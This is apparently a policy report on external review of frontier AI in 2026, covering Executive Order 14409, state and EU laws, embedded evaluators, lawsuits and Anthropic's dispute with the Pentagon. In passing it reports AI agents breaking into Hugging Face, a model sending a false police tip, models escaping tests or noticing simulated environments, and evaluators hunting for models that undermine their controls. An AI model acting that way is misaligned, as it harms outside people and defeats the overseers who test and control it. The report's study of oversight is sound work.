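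Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic had also built a classifier that stops a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier should help with accidents like the one involving the testing partner, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because Haiku was supposed to be using the web.

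Switching off the internet protects people outside the test but makes the test less realistic. Astra often noticed that UK AISI's simulated network was fake, and the more often models notice, the less testers can learn from their good behaviour. Anthropic could instead let models read live pages but require a person to approve anything they send. Waiting for approvals would mean a tester got through far fewer tasks in three days.

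The delay in Philadelphia also suggests that a short test can record misbehaviour that nobody sees before launch. Finding the tip sooner would not have changed Haiku's release, because Haiku had already been on sale for months, but it might change the release of a new model. Finding and reporting the tip took two months, and at its recent pace Anthropic releases about two models in that time. A company could reduce this problem by reviewing every transcript from its pre-release tests before approving a release, and by stating in the system card how many it had reviewed.

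### Testing time as a legal question

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier said it was the first lawsuit by a state against the company. He accused OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company and putting children at great risk (Fortune, 2026).

Florida alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market to beat Google and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state also claims that OpenAI failed to warn users about risks including self-harm, violence and addiction. It wants damages, civil penalties and court orders against the company, according to State AG Report. Florida still has to prove these allegations.

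Later in June, OpenAI said that several states investigating its users' safety had subpoenaed it. The company told Fortune (2026) that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously, would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its customers.

A short test isn't illegal in itself. To win on this point, Florida would probably have to connect the short test to a particular harm, or show that OpenAI called the product safe while knowing it had not checked properly. That could be difficult, because another month of the same tests might not have found the fault that harmed someone, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times after its launch.

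If the lawsuit leads a court to penalise OpenAI for launching too soon, other companies will have a reason to test their models for longer. But a company might also learn that written warnings from its staff can be used against it, and discourage staff from writing them. Courts could reduce that danger by counting a record of serious testing in a company's favour, even when the tests found problems.

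If the Florida case goes ahead, OpenAI may have to hand over its test schedules and its staff may have to testify. The public could then learn how long the safety team had to test GPT-4o, which so far only anonymous sources have described.

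## Review by governments, courts and independent evaluators

Florida is asking a court to judge GPT-4o two years after OpenAI released it. Other outsiders try to examine models earlier, including an intelligence agency, state and European regulators, nonprofits and a consulting firm. A few now have desks inside the companies. The questions to ask about each are whether it is independent of the company, what it may see, how long it has, whether it can stop a release, and whether it publishes what it finds.

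### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The review has four steps:

1. Three departments write a classified set of hacking tests. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks) and Homeland Security (through CISA). They also choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
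2. A developer can ask the government whether a model meets that definition, even while still building it. The NSA's director decides after consulting other security and science officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

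After that, the developer can release the model whenever it likes. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. A company can skip the review, or go through it and release the model even if it alarmed the people who tested it.

The government's 30 days come before partners get access, not before general release. A company that repeated Anthropic's Project Glasswing could give the government a month and then give its partners several more months before general release. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, far more than the three that the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6, but "up to 30 days" also allows a company to offer only two days.

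The review covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model.

The order gives the government no power to block a release, but the government has found other authority to do so. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials imposed the ban on foreign users that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. After that, a company deciding whether to volunteer its next model for review might cooperate to avoid a similar surprise ban, or might worry that showing officials a dangerous ability will lead to one.

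### The case for a secret, voluntary review

Trump nearly signed a stricter version of the order. PBS reported that he cancelled a signing event on May 21 because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. The unsigned draft would have asked developers for their models 90 days before release, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. At Anthropic's recent release pace, about three of its models would have been under review at any one time.

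A voluntary review can start sooner than a mandatory one, because Congress doesn't have to pass a law first. Companies may be more open with officials who can't use what they learn to refuse a licence. A White House spokeswoman defended the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

The government has reasons to keep its hacking tests secret. A public test would show criminals which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models on the questions. OpenAI had a similar problem with ExploitBench, whose flaws might have been in Astra's training data.

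However, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The director doesn't set the standard alone, because the order gives two other departments a part in writing the tests and setting the threshold. But all three belong to the same administration, and the director still makes the final decision.

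The federation also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access is valuable, and a company left out would have no published rule to appeal to. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, to publish criteria based on what an applicant does.

It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the government, so they are better placed to catch a technical error than to resist political pressure. Security agencies would still make the final decision.

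### What has happened since August

CBS News reported in September that officials had finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it. On October 9, the federation wrote that the title of trusted partner still had no established criteria. Classified tests have to stay secret, but officials could still publish the terms on which companies take part, so that people can see what a company gives up by volunteering and what the agencies do when a model does badly.

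US officials have also reportedly asked companies to let American agencies test models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. A government understandably wants to see its own companies' most dangerous products first. But if a company keeps its launch date, the British institute will have less time to find problems like the dangerous behaviour it found in Astra, which OpenAI's own tests had missed.

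The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, were testing models well before the order. Britain founded its institute in 2023. CAISI, which is part of NIST, began soon afterwards as the US AI Safety Institute. Both are independent of the companies but need their consent to test models, and neither can stop a release. They publish some of their findings, often in the company's system card.

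The executive order puts the security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consulting role. The NSA knows far more about hacking than almost anyone else, but a civilian institute like NIST can more easily publish its methods and can study dangers unrelated to computers.

### What California, New York and the EU require

Three laws go further than the executive order by requiring some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025.

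| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with revenue above $500 million | Similar | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model, its risk assessments and any outside testing | Similar | Test the model and reduce its risks; under the voluntary code, send the Commission a report |
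| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can regulators stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

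SB 53 legally requires some of what companies were already doing. A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A company that releases a model under an old usage policy therefore has to state the restrictions again, but the law doesn't require it to reconsider them.

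Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is one of the few ways a government learns about models the public can't use. Employees who report a catastrophic danger have legal protection against retaliation.

The duty to report incidents is narrow, and most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company could argue that it need not report such a case. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not have to be reported.

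New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee the law.

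The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to take the model off the European market, but it can't require companies to get its approval before every launch. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold. Most leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed the voluntary code of practice, which spells out how to comply, but Meta refused.

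The penalties also differ. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a violation in California, or 0.01% of its revenue. California's penalty is too small to make a large company delay a launch. The company would probably worry more about the publicity and the risk that private plaintiffs would use a finding that it broke the law in their own lawsuits.

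All three laws use computing power to identify the models that matter most. Regulators can check how much computing power a model used more easily than they can judge how dangerous it is. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models that lawmakers would have wanted to include.

Enforcement has barely begun. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. California's law has been in force for almost a year, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, still treats the state as at the start of implementation.

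SB 53 lets companies choose how to manage risk, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then meant to check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this approach suits a technology lawmakers know too little about. If lawmakers write detailed rules now, they may get stuck with bad ones, but if they wait, the harm may come first. Disclosure gives them evidence for writing better rules later.

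So far, oversight relies more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They also expect the state's early choices to matter elsewhere, since New York and Illinois have adopted a similar approach. They make a fair case for SB 53 as a first step, but a company can satisfy the law by publishing an honest report about a dangerous model and still release the model the same day.

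The study also shows how small the pool of experts is. One person who worked on it has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean W. Ball, who advised on it, now works at OpenAI. People who understand the models can improve both regulation and company practice, but regulatory staff who may later want a job at a company have a reason to be less critical of it.

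### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough because a model can do damage long before its release, as in the Hugging Face case. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning, and testers can't learn either of these by questioning the model.

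Anthropic's first embedded team came from METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require it to remove sensitive information.

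METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, shows how much that exception matters. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, an effect for which the company has struggled to define a threshold. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

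Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep such evidence secret, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the danger worse. But readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to accept anyone's interpretation without seeing the evidence. METR was at least allowed to tell readers that evidence was missing and that it mattered.

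Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges adds that an accountant with similar ties might have to refuse the job. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

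Gyges is right about the bank supervisors, who have legal authority. Anthropic could remove METR, though doing so would do Anthropic some harm because people would ask what METR had found. The social ties are harder to weigh. METR disclosed them itself, and it told readers about the redactions when it would have been more comfortable not to mention them. That is some evidence of independence, though a friendly evaluator could still be too lenient in ways that readers wouldn't notice.

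Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture does not fit that standard well. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, and it knows how large organisations use the models. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened customers away from AI would hurt its main business.

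Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has agreed on what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Financial auditors have a similar payment problem because the companies they audit pay their fees, and laws and professional rules now limit what else they can sell to those companies. No equivalent rules exist yet for AI evaluators. All large developers could pay a levy that an independent body distributes to evaluators, so that no company pays its own evaluator directly.

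### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named the organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four have published details of their agreements.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the training or controls meant to make them, or their successors, behave as intended. The team will follow models through training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits. Apollo may explain publicly what it was and wasn't able to do.

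Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined.

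Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those are the models that worried employees described to Axios in November, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the systems that frighten insiders most. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's release decisions and could act on the findings, but the committee would then be the only outside check on the company's response.

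Many researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) largely agreed, though he praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. A short pilot is a reasonable way to start giving outsiders access to valuable secrets, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. The criticism will be much harder to answer if the next agreement has the same limits.

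*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers customarily allow time for repairs, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. If a model has not yet been released, the delay could mean that customers start using it before they can read about a fault. Assessors could avoid this by announcing before launch that they had found a serious problem and describing it later.

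### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The Accord brought in companies that had made no such promise before. Google, Meta and xAI signed it, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI had few safety staff when Grok was editing photographs to undress the people in them. Investors and journalists can now ask each company who its auditor is.

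Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies choose their auditors, and the voluntary agreement doesn't oblige them to delay a model that an auditor dislikes. OpenAI presents its embedded pilots as meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true even though they don't meet Altman's own pledge, which suggests that the Accord doesn't require much. The administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

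### Proposals for a power to block releases

So far, no American reviewer can stop a release. Amodei has argued since June 2026 that the government should be able to. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that officials should block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published around the same time, proposed that every frontier developer publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

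Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
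- **Mandatory testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For example, a company might have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.
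- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily, including a 14-day wait of the kind in the fourth principle. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a law is needed because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. He adds that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

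Giving officials the power to block training as well as release would fix a weakness in every arrangement described above. A review just before launch comes too late for a model that has already been in use inside the company for months. But officials could also use this power to punish a company they disliked or to favour another. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

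An agency also needs enough staff to use its legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and the developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a rule would be effective only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up. Requiring developers to wait until the agency finishes would protect the public better, but an understaffed agency could then hold up harmless models for months. A sensible compromise might let the agency extend the deadline when it can point to a specific danger.

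The law's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the results of inaction. For now, the European Commission and the courts have the strongest legal powers over American models.

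### A suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which Congress has not done. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

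The approach has some logic, because California's unfair competition law is deliberately broad and lets judges order a company to stop a practice. If a chemical company's chief executive said its new factory might kill everyone in town, few people would object to the neighbours suing before it opened.

The nonprofits face large obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources in response, which may help the nonprofits. They must still persuade a judge that building a model is unfair even before it has done the harm they fear. A judge might also hesitate to halt an industry when the state's legislators chose, in SB 53, to require disclosure instead.

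The case could matter even if the nonprofits lose. A court can order companies to hand over documents that no voluntary evaluator would see, and the public can usually read the parties' filings. But quoting executives' warnings against them, like using internal safety memos in the Florida case, may lead them to stop giving warnings.

### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA.

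The companies replied on December 5, 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The request concerns research results, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover. The government knew about the results only because the companies had reported them. The case for caution is strong because replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years, and an attack that became public too early could expose everyone who had not yet switched.

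The NSA is an awkward choice of reviewer, though, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness that nobody else knows about helps it break them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose their findings carefully but not slow down, since discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies. If other researchers can find the same weaknesses with their own models, a pause at two companies would mainly delay fixing them.

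### The reviewers compared

The times for the government institutes come from their published work on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

| Reviewer | Independent of the company? | What it may see | Time | Can it stop a release? | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and other agencies under Order 14409 | Yes | Covered models that companies offer | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Not under the order | No, the tests are classified |
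| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Yes, but they need its consent | Whatever access the company grants | Three working days to eight days | No | Some findings |
| California under SB 53 | Yes | Public reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | No review before release | No | Yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 |
| European Commission | Yes | Company reports; it can demand documents and access to models | No fixed limit | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model | Not the companies' full reports |
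| METR at Anthropic | A nonprofit, with social ties to AI companies | Internal tools, much as an employee would | Ongoing | No | Yes, with redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | A commercial partner | Access like an employee's, with standards unsettled | Ongoing | No | Not settled |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | An outside organisation that has worked with OpenAI before | Training, tests and internal use, within limits | Four months | No | Yes, including the limits on its work |
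| Transluce at OpenAI | An unpaid nonprofit | A handful of models and selected tests | Six weeks | No | Yes, except on internal-only models |
| Courts | Yes | Documents that the parties must hand over | Often years | Yes, by injunction | Rulings and most filings |

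## When a government customer wants different rules

The US government also buys AI models, and it has asked for fewer restrictions on how it uses them. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two have been in court since March.

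### The terms before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of it.

The department's usage policy was looser than the one for the public. By January 2026 it allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start.

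Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two bans. It couldn't see the department's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

### Three days to agree

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

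Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could kill the wrong people. It objected to surveillance partly because, it argued, AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of phones but have too few analysts to study them all. A model could analyze the rest without any change in the law.

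An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

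On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

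Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The department wrote its formal justification afterwards. Michael's four-page memo is dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That same day, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

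The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude in work for the department. Still, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or questions about the government's actions.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published the main clauses on February 28 and added stronger language about surveillance on March 2. The table compares OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) with the terms Anthropic had before the dispute.

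| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI, February 27 | OpenAI's addition, March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Whatever the tailored usage policy allowed | "All lawful purposes", with limits | No change |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing legal authorities define it | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data |
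| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control | No change |
| Who can check | The department; Anthropic couldn't see the prompts | The department and OpenAI, which has cleared staff involved | No change |
| Technical safeguards | Claude's training, and a monitor that couldn't block anything | Access only through the cloud, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | No change |

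OpenAI said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing because the first two limits looked like the demands that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail. The wording may partly explain the different outcomes. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons applied regardless of what the law allowed, while OpenAI's published clause applies only where law or policy requires human control.

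The department writes some of that policy itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the department can't loosen the limits by changing the rules later. The published clause gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons but not for the "Department policy" on human control. Other parts of the contract may settle which version of that policy applies, but OpenAI has not published them.

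The March 2 addition is an improvement because it covers personal data bought from companies and protects individual Americans, whereas Anthropic's ban covered only mass surveillance. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

But the new language forbids only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. If analysts searching for a foreign spy also collected thousands of Americans' messages, the two sides could disagree about whether that was deliberate. The published clauses don't name anyone to settle such a disagreement. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

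OpenAI's stronger argument is about enforcement. It criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and the court record suggests this was a fair description of Claude Gov. OpenAI can at least block the forbidden requests that its classifiers detect.

Some forbidden work would be hard to recognise, though. A request to match two lists of names may look the same whether the lists hold foreign soldiers or American protesters. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only agreement rules out. That restriction would keep the model out of a drone that has to work without a connection, but a weapon with a reliable link could in principle take instructions from a model on a distant server.

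OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had used two laws. The older one, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

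A California judge blocked the government's actions under the first law on March 26. On April 8 the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the second law. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

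Anthropic won the California case on August 27. The court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a hearing first. The department had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The judge said the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

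Four weeks later, on September 25, the Washington court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't switch off a deployed model. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

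The two courts also saw the government's motives differently. The California judge found that Anthropic's public statements had led to the punishment. The Washington majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported regulating AI. But the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

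Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning may matter for OpenAI, which runs and updates the classifiers that check the department's requests. OpenAI could therefore interrupt the department's work more easily than Anthropic could with a model it had already delivered. The department accepted this arrangement anyway, which suggests that it did not consider a supplier a risk because of its technical power alone. But the majority's reading could let a future secretary treat the same safeguards as "manipulation". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, also warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s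 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's article appeared.

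The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stood in early December, although the California court had set aside the other one. The department had expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Yet the California ruling cites news reports from the spring that the NSA, which is part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

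### Exceptions in the November 2026 policy

Anthropic can still offer a government different rules. Its November 2026 usage policy allows it to "tailor use restrictions" in a contract if three conditions hold:

- The customer is a government body.
- The changes fit its public mission and legal powers.
- Anthropic judges that the contract's limits and the safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

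The clause predates the dispute, and a military customer needs it for much of its work. The public rules forbid designing weapons, running targeting software and using Claude for "battlefield management". Amodei wrote in March that Claude had helped the department with operational planning and cyber operations.

The clause leaves almost everything to Anthropic's judgement. It lists no rules that the company can't waive, not even the two it went to court over, and it doesn't require Anthropic to tell the public what it has allowed. The "applicable safeguards" don't have to include a filter or any monitoring by Anthropic.

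In September 2025, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as its example of an exception and said that the limits on weapons and domestic surveillance would remain. By January 2026, the department's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations, which readers of that page had little reason to expect. Without revealing any military operation, Anthropic could publish a short list of rules that no contract can change and the kinds of use it has allowed for each type of agency.

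### Who should decide

The department holds that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Nobody voted for Amodei, and voters can't remove him if his rules turn out badly. If each supplier sets its own limits, commanders might also have to check several companies' terms before an operation. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

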